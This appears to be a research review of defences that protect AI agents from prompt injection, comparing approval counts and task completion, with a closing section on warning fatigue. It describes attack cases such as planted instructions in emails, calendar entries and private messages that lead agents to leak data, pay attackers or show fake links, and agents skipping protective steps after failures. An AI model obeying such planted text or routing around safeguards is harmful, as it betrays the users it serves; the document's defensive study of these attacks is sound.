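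Even a small chance of a block at each step adds up over a long task. Suppose the policy blocks one in ten of an agent's calls under a restrictive label, each independently of the others, and any block ends the task. A task with 4 such calls finishes 66 percent of the time, and one with 12 finishes 28 percent of the time. If a user approves the blocked calls instead, the 12-call task can always continue, with an average of 1.2 interruptions.

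## Counting the approvals a flow policy asks for

A blocked call does not have to end a task if a user can approve it. Earlier studies in effect gave unprotected agents unlimited approvals and protected agents none, and they found that flow control lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Kolluri and colleagues therefore compare agents by how many approvals they need.

The baseline is a plain agent that asks for approval before every consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, works similarly. It runs read-only tools on its own but asks before using others.

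With GPT-5, FIDES without approvals scored 15 points below the plain agent with unlimited approvals. When neither agent had approvals, FIDES scored 22 points higher than the plain agent, which completed only 35.1 percent of tasks because it could finish only those that needed no consequential action.

### Approval load and TCR@k

Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that need approval. For an agent with labels, these are the calls that break the flow policy. For the plain agent, they are all its consequential calls. Kolluri and colleagues define two measures over a set of n tasks:

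approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes entirely on its own, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals. Here is a made-up example with five tasks:

| Task | Completed | Approvals, plain agent | Approvals, agent with labels |
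|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is on today's calendar | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Email the team a time the user chose, then book the room | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Read an emailed invoice and pay it | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Carry out three requests from an email | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Rebook a cancelled flight | no | 2 | 5 |

The plain agent's load is 0 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, and labels reduce it to 4. With labels, TCR@0 rises from 20 to 40 percent and TCR@1 from 40 to 60 percent, while TCR@3 stays at 80 percent.

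The failed flight booking doesn't count towards either load. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a user would have refused some of the agent's calls and given up. In most of the failed runs they saw, the agent kept retrying actions that the policy had blocked. But a real user would have answered a few prompts before giving up, so the true load is higher. An agent can also lower its load by failing the tasks that need approvals, so the load is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

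### How Prudentia avoids asking

The planning model in FIDES isn't given the policy, so it may open an untrusted variable early and then need approval for calls it could have made without approval beforehand. Prudentia's planning model is given the policy, along with instructions to interrupt the user as little as possible.

Before opening a variable, the model has to write down what it expects to find, why the quarantined model can't do the job, and which later calls will need approval. It should also make any calls that need a trusted context before it opens anything. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, or open it without endorsement and get an approval for each later call that needs a trusted context.

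The instructions tell the model to ask for endorsement if it expects to make more than one such call. The published formula for v(τ) counts only calls, but Kolluri and colleagues' written definition covers every interruption, and the model's instructions count an endorsement as one interruption.

In one logged run, the user wanted summaries of three appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent predicted that it would make no consequential calls, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without endorsement and finished without interrupting the user. However, the policy treats showing text to the user as harmless, so an instruction planted in one of the calendar entries could have made the agent give the user a fake link without triggering an approval prompt.

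The policy engine still checks every call, so a bad plan leads to extra prompts or a failed task but doesn't let a forbidden call through.

### Ten to-do items in one email

For the ten-item to-do email, endorsement replaces ten approval prompts with one, but the user gives up some control in return.

With ten prompts, the user sees each call, including its recipient and amount, so if the agent misreads the fourth item, the user can stop that call and let the rest go ahead. A single endorsement shows the user the email but none of the calls that follow from it.

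Endorsement also affects confidentiality, because Prudentia lets the agent send data if either the trusted-action rule or the permitted-flow rule is satisfied. Suppose one line of the email asks the agent to send the user's client list to an accountant who isn't allowed to read it. If the agent opened the email without endorsement, neither rule is satisfied and the user gets a prompt. But if the user endorsed the email, the context is still trusted, so the agent can send the list without a prompt.

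The approval load counts each endorsement and each approval as one interruption. But checking a long email for a hidden instruction is harder than checking a single payment, so an endorsement may take much more effort than an approval.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower kind of permission. Its agent hides the untrusted parts of web pages. When the agent needs free text from a hidden part, a quarantined model extracts an answer. The user sees the agent's question, the source text and the proposed answer, which they can approve, reject or edit.

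For the to-do email, the user could approve an extracted list of ten items. That would still take one approval prompt, but the rest of the email would never reach the planning model. The user still wouldn't see the tool calls.

### Approvals on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues also counted the approvals in their attack-free AgentDojo runs. The "plain agent with labels" hides nothing from the model and requests approval only when a tool call breaks a rule.

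| Model | Agent | Approval load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Plain agent | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | Plain agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | Plain agent | 48.6 | 32.8% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| o4-mini | Plain agent with labels | 34.6 | 42.5% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
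| o4-mini | FIDES | 36.8 | 53.2% | 68.5% | 75.7% |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 19.2 | 59.4% | 70.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | Plain agent | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | Plain agent with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

With o3-mini, labels alone removed a third of the approvals without changing how many tasks the agent completed. FIDES removed many more by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context.

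With o4-mini, FIDES needed slightly more approvals than the plain agent with labels, even though it completed more tasks without approval. Its approvals were concentrated in fewer tasks, a few of which needed five or more. Prudentia needed roughly half as many approvals as FIDES. Its task completion rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, which is within the variation between runs.

GPT-5 benefited most from being given the policy. It needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed with Prudentia, compared with about one for every two with FIDES.

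Allowing one approval per task greatly reduces these differences. With o3-mini, Prudentia's lead over the plain agent falls from 35 points at TCR@0 to 12 at TCR@1, because most AgentDojo tasks that need any approval need only one. A user who doesn't mind one approval prompt per task therefore gains less from flow control than TCR@0 suggests. Longer tasks could need more approvals.

Just after discussing o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues write that labels raised TCR@0 by 9.7 points and that FIDES added another 10.7. Those are the gains for o4-mini. The paper's table gives 11.2 and 14.6 points for o3-mini, so the text understates the improvement if it refers to o3-mini.

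The paper also states that Prudentia consistently reduces the load compared with every alternative. This is true for the three reasoning models in the table but not for GPT-4o, where Prudentia's load was 23.8 and FIDES's was 7.8. FIDES's task completion rate was about 5 percentage points lower, which kept its load down, but it did better than Prudentia when no approvals were available.

### No approvals on WASP

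WASP is a benchmark for web-browsing agents, set on simulated copies of GitLab (a code-sharing site) and Reddit (a forum). It has 84 cases, which combine 21 attacker goals, two ordinary tasks (posting a comment and upvoting a post), and two wordings of each attack.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four models. The plain agent needed an average of 2.9 to 3.7 approvals per task on GitLab and 1.0 to 1.7 on Reddit. Prudentia needed no approvals with any model. Between 15 and 61 percent of attacks diverted the plain agent from the user's task, depending on the model and the site, and none diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks in every comparison, partly because the injected instructions often confused the plain agent.

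The load is zero mainly because the tasks are simple. An agent doesn't need to read a post to upvote it or to leave a comment the user has dictated, so Prudentia keeps the post in a variable and the agent's context stays trusted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES would do about as well for the same reason.

The baseline also makes the reduction look large. It counts clicking, typing, pressing a key, switching tabs and going back as consequential actions, so the plain agent needs several approvals to post one comment. A product that asked only once, just before posting, would start with far fewer approvals.

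Nikolić and colleagues changed the GitLab task so that the agent has to use the issue's text. The agent should comment "we are on it" if the issue mentions critical data loss, and otherwise promise a reply on Monday. Their own agent completes this task using a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. Prudentia also keeps the quarantined model's answers in variables, so its planning model would have to read the issue itself. The user would then have to approve the later clicks and typing, or endorse a text that might contain the attack.

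### Harder browser tasks

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Prudentia, used the same measures on a more varied set of browser tasks. Their benchmark has 28 linked websites and 56 ordinary tasks, 15 of them data-dependent. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

The SPIDES agent hides untrusted and private parts of web pages and lets the model open them when necessary. It averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task. SOPGuard, a defence that prompts the user for approval when an agent carries data from one website to another, averaged 0.22.

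SOPGuard asked for approval less often partly because it checks for fewer kinds of harm. When the researchers let an attacker control any model that had read untrusted text, 53 to 73 percent of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. In one attack, a private message told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile on the same site. This attack succeeded in all 25 runs against SOPGuard, which never asked for approval, while SPIDES blocked it every time.

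SOPGuard can also require too many approvals. In one ordinary task, an agent had to look up a speaker's regular price on one site and check it against a discount on another. SOPGuard required 33 approvals over 25 runs, with at least one in every run, because the agent had to carry the product's name between the sites. SPIDES required none in 21 of the runs and nine in total across the other four.

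Zverev and colleagues then added approvals to the other defences until each gave the same guarantees as SPIDES. With up to eight approvals allowed per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with every model.

### Assuming a perfect user

None of these counts involved real users. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user approves every legitimate call and stops every harmful one. For one class of attacks, Zverev and colleagues had another language model check whether the attacker's data had influenced a call, and refused the call if so. A person looking at an approval prompt would not have that information.

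Two other papers simulate less reliable users. One of them, *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), includes a user who reads a summary taken from the web page. This user approves the action unless the summary contains one of five alarming words, such as "delete" or "transfer", and the original task doesn't. The paper notes that a forged, harmless-looking summary fools this user by design, so the simulation can't show how often it would fool a person.

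*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) replays AgentDojo's tool calls with several simulated users. One compares every detail of a request with what the task requires, and the paper calls this user "better than any person". A careless user approves 30 percent of requests without reading them. If an attacker can trigger three separate prompts, this user has about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of approving at least one unread. A third user becomes more likely to approve as the number of prompts grows.

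If real users resemble the third user, assuming a perfect user leads us to underestimate the value of a low approval load. An agent that asks less often would be both less annoying and safer, because users would pay more attention to the remaining prompts. But the same assumption also makes endorsement look safer, since a perfect user always notices the bad item in the to-do email.

Kolluri and colleagues also assume that approvals are needed only for security. They acknowledge that flow checks don't catch a model's own mistakes, and that some approvals exist to meet safety, regulatory or ethical standards. An accounts department that wants someone to check every payment for errors will still need one approval per payment with Prudentia, however few of those payments break the flow policy.

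## Experiments with agents that recover from a blocked action

When a flow policy stops a task, an agent can ask the user. Researchers have also built agents that label data more precisely, take another permitted route, or use an error message to correct the call. Recovery can be unsafe. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) caused failures in protective steps, such as scanning a file before uploading it. The agent went ahead without the protection in 50 runs and finished the task in 39 of them.

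### Keeping only the labels that mattered

FIDES gives everything the model writes the label of its whole context. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) instead drop the labels of documents that made no real difference to the answer. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City, and a search returns a trusted page and an untrusted page with similar figures. The trusted page alone would have been enough, so the answer doesn't need an untrusted label.

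Their software works like this:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The software sets aside the documents with the most restrictive labels and measures how likely the model finds the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the software adopts the less restrictive label and tries to relax it further.
4. The model answers again from the remaining documents only. The software returns this second answer with the new label.

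"Nearly as likely" is measured by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric average probability that the model gives each token of the answer. Setting documents aside may raise the perplexity by at most λ, which was 0.2 in the agent tests. If the average probability falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.33 and the new label is accepted. If the probability falls to 0.50 instead, the perplexity rises to 2.00 and the old label stays.

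The fourth step keeps the label correct even if the estimate is wrong. If the software sets aside a document that did matter, the second answer may be worse, but it is still generated without that document's text.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a less restrictive label. Two sizes of Llama-2, now an old model, found that label in 17 and 19 of the 20, and the second answers were about as good as the first. Both did worse on news articles. Of 647 questions that allowed a less restrictive label, the smaller model found it for 57 percent and the larger for 39 percent. About 23 percent of the smaller model's less restrictive labels left out a source that the answer needed. These experiments measured labels and answers, so they don't show how many more tasks an agent would finish.

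The method can recover only the losses caused by coarse labels. If Acme's account number appears only in Acme's email, setting the email aside removes the number too, and the label stays untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a trusted source can in effect endorse a fact by repeating it, because the model can then get the fact from that source. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the software from relaxing the label, which blocks useful work without violating the policy.

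### Hiding what the next step does not need

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to each step of a tool-using agent. Before the model chooses a call, a screener estimates which parts of the history are relevant. The software joins the labels of those parts and hides everything with a more restrictive label, and the model then chooses a call using what remains. If the call still breaks the policy, the software asks the user to approve it.

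Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a second language model to identify which parts of the agent's history matter. The other has the agent draft its next message, then uses a small open model to calculate attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the history affected the draft. A small neural network uses these scores to label each part as relevant or not. The network was trained on 40 AgentDojo cases and reached 81 percent accuracy in testing.

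With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, they report a 2 percent loss of task success under attack. Their detailed results give a loss of less than 1 percent with the model judge and 3 percent with the attention screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10 percent with the judge and 7.4 percent with the screener. These larger figures better measure how much the protection reduces task success, because attacks also make the unprotected agent fail at its task, which narrows the gap between it and the protected agent.

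The loss was much larger than average in Slack, where the agent completed only 22 percent of tasks with the model judge and 33 percent with attention scores. Many of those tasks involve acting on untrusted web pages. In these tests the software skipped every call that needed approval, so the agent would probably finish more with a user present. On the banking tasks, either screener roughly doubled the cost and running time.

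No attack that violated the policy succeeded. One workspace attack succeeded without violating the policy because the benchmark labeled the text containing the injection as the user's own.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data. An agent that asked before every call interrupted the user unnecessarily in 11 of them, compared with 3 for the model judge and 6 for the attention screener. In 4 tasks, each screener failed to ask when it should have.

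They argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security. If it marks too much as relevant, the user gets needless prompts, and if it marks too little, the model lacks information it needs. Neither mistake breaks the flow policy, but missing information can still cause a harmful action. Suppose the user says "pay Acme the usual 120 unless they have emailed to cancel". If the screener leaves out the cancellation, the agent pays from a trusted context, so the engine allows the payment.

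The screener also reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to influence which label it picks. The choice among four labels carries at most 2 bits per step, but those bits add up over a long task, as they do with FIDES's typed answers.

### Why more reading cannot clear a release block

Kravchenko and colleagues keep the cautious labels, but after a blocked action their framework, APPA, shows the agent which routes its policy still allows.

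One of their theorems explains why the agent needs such a route. Suppose Alex's agent has read the emails from Priya and Marco, so only Alex may read what it writes next. To reply to Marco, the agent needs a label that includes him. But reading another document can only shorten the list:

{Alex} ∩ (readers of the next document) ⊆ {Alex}

Reading another document cannot put Marco back or make an untrusted context trusted again, so searching for more evidence does not help an agent get past this kind of block. The agent needs approval for that call or a transformation that gives the data a different label. It can also avoid the block by reading the data somewhere else from the start.

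APPA offers these routes:

- **A one-call ruling.** This is the single-use approval of one exact call, which leaves the labels unchanged.
- **A registered sanitizer.** A program that the developer has approved in advance produces a safer version of the data. In one test task, a redactor helps the agent email the name of a new employee's "onboarding buddy" without the rest of a confidential personnel file.
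- **A disposable child branch.** A temporary copy of the agent starts with its parent's context and label, then reads the restricted data. If the parent discards the copy, its own label stays as it was. If the copy returns a value in an approved form, the policy can let the parent use it without a more restrictive label. Anything the copy has already sent or changed outside stays sent or changed.

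Other blocks depend on the order of events. If the policy requires an entry in the legal log before the agent sends contract terms, the agent can clear the block by making the entry.

### APPA's 6,600 test runs

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 3,600 episodes on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 security tasks, and 3,000 on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that they designed alongside APPA. Half of the episodes used ordinary prompts, and the other half used a "chaos" prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data. APPA enforced its policies in 1,320 episodes, and the rest tested other defences and agents without enforcement.

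The table gives completion rates, with the share of successful attacks in brackets. "No enforcement" means the unmodified agent on AgentThreatBench, and APPA with an open policy on Bench-Corp. No attack succeeded against APPA with its policies on.

| Benchmark and model | No enforcement, ordinary prompt | APPA, ordinary prompt | No enforcement, chaos prompt | APPA, chaos prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
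| AgentThreatBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% (14.2%) | 69.2% | 85.0% (50.0%) | 70.0% |
| AgentThreatBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.5% (13.3%) | 64.2% | 97.5% (66.7%) | 69.2% |
| AgentThreatBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.7% (11.7%) | 75.8% | 95.0% (40.0%) | 76.7% |
| Bench-Corp, GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% (31%) | 87% | 91% (35%) | 89% |
| Bench-Corp, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% (33%) | 90% | 92% (38%) | 89% |
| Bench-Corp, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% (30%) | 89% | 92% (30%) | 91% |

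On AgentThreatBench, APPA's task completion rate was 14 to 28 points lower than the unmodified agent's. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. In three tasks, APPA usually gave a correct answer that lacked the exact phrase the scoring program checks for, and counting those answers would raise its scores by about 12 points.

On Bench-Corp, APPA lost at most 4 points, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the same team wrote the tasks, the policies and the recovery tools. The team also has a commercial interest, since the paper's corresponding author has an Archestra address and Archestra (2025) announced raising $3.3 million to build a security platform for companies' AI agents.

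The most informative test removed parts of APPA. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, the full system completed 88 percent of tasks. It completed 56.5 percent without child branches and 35 percent when refusals came without a recovery plan. No attack succeeded in any version, so blocking alone was enough to stop these attacks, and recovery raised completion by 53 percentage points. The gain was this large because the tasks were designed to need recovery.

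Kravchenko and colleagues also compared APPA with two versions of FIDES, which completed 36 to 46 percent of Bench-Corp and let 26 to 35 percent of attacks through. But the policies they wrote for FIDES left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, including exactly who may receive each message, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-configured FIDES would perform.

No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the true attack success rate would be below about 0.23 percent with 95 percent confidence. But they repeat only 44 task designs, so the evidence is weaker than that.

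APPA's guarantee now depends on whether each approved exception is right. A wrong ruling by a person or model lets one bad call through, but a faulty sanitizer can leak data every time the agent uses it. A hijacked child branch can also still return a false value. Kravchenko and colleagues don't report how many rulings the agents needed, and they leave approval fatigue to future work.

### Error messages that point to a permitted route

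Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, give the agent a specific explanation when a call breaks a rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to rebuy a T-shirt. During checkout the agent opens an email to find a verification code, and another email tells it to buy diet pills. The recovery works like this:

1. The agent proposes adding the pills to the cart. The software treats the call as a new row in a database table of that tool's inputs.
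2. The database checks the row against the policy, which requires the product number to match the T-shirt in the user's order history.
3. The check fails, so the tool doesn't run. The agent receives the failed rule, a message such as "Buy shirt from order history", and the names of the tables it should use.
4. The agent writes a database query that takes the product number from the order history, and the database checks the new call.

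Summers and colleagues measured the value of the message by running Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn with three responses to a broken rule. All three reduced successful attacks to about zero.

| Response to a broken rule | Change in task success compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2 points |
| Let the agent retry, with a generic warning | −10.5 points |
| Let the agent retry, with the specific message | +6.5 points |

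The specific message therefore raised task completion by 17 points more than a generic one did. With it, the agent completed 61 percent of tasks and no attack succeeded. These runs all contained attacks, so the 6.5-point gain includes tasks that an attack would otherwise have made the agent fail, and it doesn't show that the policy improves an agent that isn't under attack.

Averaged over five open-weight models, task success on AgentDojo's workspace tasks rose by 12.7 points and attack success fell by 23.7 points. On AgentDyn, task success rose by 6.5 points and attack success fell by 40.9 points. On AgentLeak, which measures only leaks of private data, attack success fell by 66.9 points. On WildClawBench, which has only 10 safety tasks, attack success fell by 25 points, and task success rose by 8 points excluding Qwen3, whose score fell. Average attack success on the four benchmarks ranged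 from 30 to 74 percent before the change and from 0.2 to 14 percent after it. Summers and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models because those already resisted attacks like the ones in AgentDojo, AgentDyn and WildClawBench.

A specific refusal message can reveal protected data. After a refusal, *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) sends the agent only a fixed template with a reason code and a hint, such as to save a draft for confirmation. This keeps protected text out of the message but gives the agent less information about how to correct the call.

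### Policies written by a model

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules for Environment Steering from each user's request and a description of the tools. Summers and colleagues corrected the rules for ten tasks by hand and used some of them as examples for the rest. They acknowledge that the generated policies contain false positives, which block legitimate actions, and false negatives, which miss harmful ones, but they don't give a rate for either. Kimi K2.5 did almost perfectly on AgentDojo with no defence, but its task success fell under Environment Steering because the generated policies were too strict.

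One of their published examples shows how this can happen. They instructed the model not to restrict web browsing when a request names no website, since a blanket ban would break legitimate work. But for the request "Please buy a smart watch for me", the model wrote rules banning every web page and web form. The agent could still buy a watch with the shop's own tools, but it couldn't read a review elsewhere first. If it tried, the error message would steer it away from something the user might want.

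Some rules also depend on a model's judgement while the agent runs. AgentDyn's attacks put useful information and malicious instructions in the same document, so Summers and colleagues have a model check the text for instructions aimed at the agent. If the user's request doesn't name a payee, their sample rules allow a transfer to any account number in a bill the agent has fetched, as long as the check finds no such instructions. The agent could then pay a new supplier, which a policy requiring trusted arguments would prevent. But a forged bill with the attacker's account number and no suspicious instructions could also pass the check.

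Retries give a hijacked agent more chances to get past a fallible judge. If the judge missed 2 percent of harmful calls, independently each time, an agent with ten attempts would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A fixed rule about saved payees would block all ten attempts.

### Comparing the recovery methods

| Method | Work regained | Attacks seen | What must be right for the protection to hold |
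|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | A better label in 17 to 19 of 20 conversations; task completion not measured | Not measured | Source labels and the software that reruns the model |
| RTBAS | Task success within 7.4 to 10 percent of no defence, without attacks | None that broke the policy; one through a wrong label | Source labels, policies, the software that hides data, and users' approvals |
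| APPA | From 35% to 88% on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 in 1,320 episodes | Tool descriptions, sanitizers, accepted return values, and whoever makes rulings |
| Environment Steering | From 36.2 points below no defence to 6.5 above, on AgentDyn with Qwen3 | 0% in that test; 0.2% to 14% on average across four benchmarks | Generated policies, data tracking, and the model that checks text |

The methods can't be ranked by their completion figures. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4o on all four AgentDojo suites, while Summers and colleagues used open-weight models on one suite and ran attacks throughout. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out, partly because GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, resisted every attack they tried there, and partly because the benchmark's tasks end too soon to show the benefit of keeping a clean context. The attack success rates aren't comparable either, because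 each team chose different attacks and defined success differently.

The comparisons within each paper are more useful. APPA and Environment Steering both did far better when a refusal included a usable next step than when it ended the attempt, and neither let more attacks through as a result. Neither paper reports the number of approvals per completed task, so it is unclear how either would compare with Prudentia on that measure.

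## Habituation to security warnings before AI agents

The approval counts for Prudentia and other agents are based on the assumption that users read every prompt. Long before agents began asking for approval, researchers studied how people respond to browser warnings, app permissions and hospital alerts. People often clicked through them, partly because they saw them repeatedly but also for other reasons.

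### Four reasons to click yes

Habituation means that a person responds less to something after encountering it many times. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain it with a theory from psychology. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with that model, and if they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen. The response partly recovers after a break, and a warning that looks different can revive it.

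Habituation happens without a conscious decision and affects whether someone notices a warning. Vance and colleagues distinguish it from habit, a learned sequence of actions, such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears, that affects what the person does about the warning.

Apart from habituation, users may approve a prompt because they do not understand it, have correctly judged that most alarms are false, or have no other practical way to finish the job.

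| Why the user clicks yes | Typical sign | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Careful answers at first, then fewer, with some recovery after a break | Fewer prompts, or a changing appearance |
| The prompt is unclear | Poor answers from the first prompt on | Clearer wording |
| Most alarms are false | Yes to the kinds of prompt that are usually false, no to others | More accurate alarms |
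| No practical alternative | The user sees the risk and proceeds anyway | A safe way to finish the task |

The causes can also combine. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that people may always pick the option that lets them keep working, especially if they don't understand the risk. Experts may understand a warning and still dismiss it as unimportant.

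Android phones once showed a list of permissions before installing an app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and ran a laboratory study with 25 to see whether people read the list. According to slides by one of the team, Egelman (2012), 17.5 percent of survey respondents said they looked at permissions, and 17 percent of laboratory participants did so while installing an app. In the laboratory, 42 percent did not know that permissions existed.

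People who don't know about the permissions list can't have judged it to be a false alarm. But these figures don't show whether they had learned to ignore it over many installations or had never paid attention to it. Someone who objected to a permission could cancel the installation, but that was little use to a person who wanted the app.

### Five days in a brain scanner

Anderson, Vance and colleagues looked for habituation directly, using brain scans and eye tracking. In their first, single-session experiments, activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings were repeated, and people's eyes paused on fewer points of the image.

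In the 2018 paper's experiment, 15 people spent half an hour a day in a scanner on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 260 images of warnings and ordinary software, for three seconds each, and rated how severe the content was. Half of the warnings looked the same every time, while the rest varied, with an added symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow.

Participants' eyes paused an average of 9.1 times per warning on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, their eyes paused about 0.76 fewer times on a warning's fourth showing than on its first. Overnight, they regained about 0.37 pauses, roughly half of the day's loss.

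Within a day, attention to the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than attention to unchanging ones, but it recovered no better overnight. The participants made no decisions and risked nothing, so the scans can't show whether people who pay less attention to warnings also make worse decisions.

### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues tested that in a second experiment. Students used their own phones to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store showed a list of permissions. The students were told to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. If they reviewed too many such apps, they risked losing course credit.

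The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw an average of 4.7 permission lists a day. At the start, they refused 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group whose lists always had the same design refused 55 percent. A second group, whose lists kept changing in appearance, refused 76 percent.

Refusals declined gradually. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional list in the unchanging design lowered the odds of a refusal by 2.7 percent. Over the 71 or so lists that a student saw in three weeks, that reduces the odds from about 8:1 to about 1.2:1.

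The students probably didn't misunderstand the permissions, because they had passed a quiz on which ones to refuse. They could also choose a different app. However, the risky apps were harmless, so students who installed one may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter, and three weeks of ranking obscure apps may have bored them. Both groups had those experiences, so the 21-point difference between them probably comes from attention. The second group's 11-point drop could have any of these causes.

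### Browser warnings that people heeded

Most people heed some security warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how Firefox and Chrome users who shared usage statistics responded to 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. These included certificate warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity.

| Warning | Users who clicked through, Firefox | Users who clicked through, Chrome |
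|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while certificate warnings often appeared on legitimate sites that were badly configured. This pattern is what one would expect if users had learned which warnings to believe.

Chrome's certificate warning took one click to dismiss and Firefox's took three, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this explains the gap in click-through rates. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet a larger share of Chrome users clicked through. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84 percent also made the third, so they seem to have decided once to proceed and then clicked as many times as they had to.

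Part of the gap comes from how the browsers worked. Firefox remembered an exception, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times, they click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50 percent) but nine of ten in Chrome (90 percent). Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

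Chrome's repeated warnings may also have made people pay less attention. The most common certificate error, an issuer the browser didn't trust, made up 56 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings. Users clicked through 82 percent of these, half of them within about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18 percent, and users clicked through 57 percent of those, half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but people may equally have learned from experience that the common error was harmless.

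Google later redesigned the certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice. After the new warning was released in Chrome 37, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 percent.

Laboratory studies had found worse results. In one that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 80 percent of Firefox users clicked through a certificate warning on their bank's site. But 46 percent of the study's participants said they had clicked through warnings because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. People also want to finish tasks outside the laboratory, such as when they are waiting for an agent to book a flight.

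### Designs that force attention

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues ran three experiments on "attractors", changes to a dialog that draw the user's attention to the information that matters for the decision. Some attractors were purely visual, while others temporarily blocked the risky option to redirect attention to the important text.

In the same work, according to a review by Vance and colleagues, only 14 percent of users immediately noticed that a dialog's message had changed after they had seen the dialog many times in quick succession. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. In another experiment in the review, people ignored fewer warnings in risky situations when the option buttons appeared in random positions.

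The browser data suggest that requiring extra clicks does little on its own to stop people from proceeding. Few people who had already clicked twice were deterred by a third click, and users opened the longer explanation for only 1.6 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings. If an approval prompt puts the payee's account number behind a "details" link, most users will probably never see it.

### Doctors and drug alerts

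Hospital software warns clinicians when two drugs may interact badly, but clinicians can usually override the alert and prescribe both. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of these alerts and puts the overall override rate at 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

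A high override rate may mean that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts or that the alerts are poor. The share of alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, and only five of the studies looked at patient outcomes.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* shows how misleading an override rate can be. At one large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and made recommendations in only 3.2 percent of them. One combination of two kinds of anticoagulant caused half of all the alerts. The software often checked too long a period or ignored facts about the patient, such as heart measurements.

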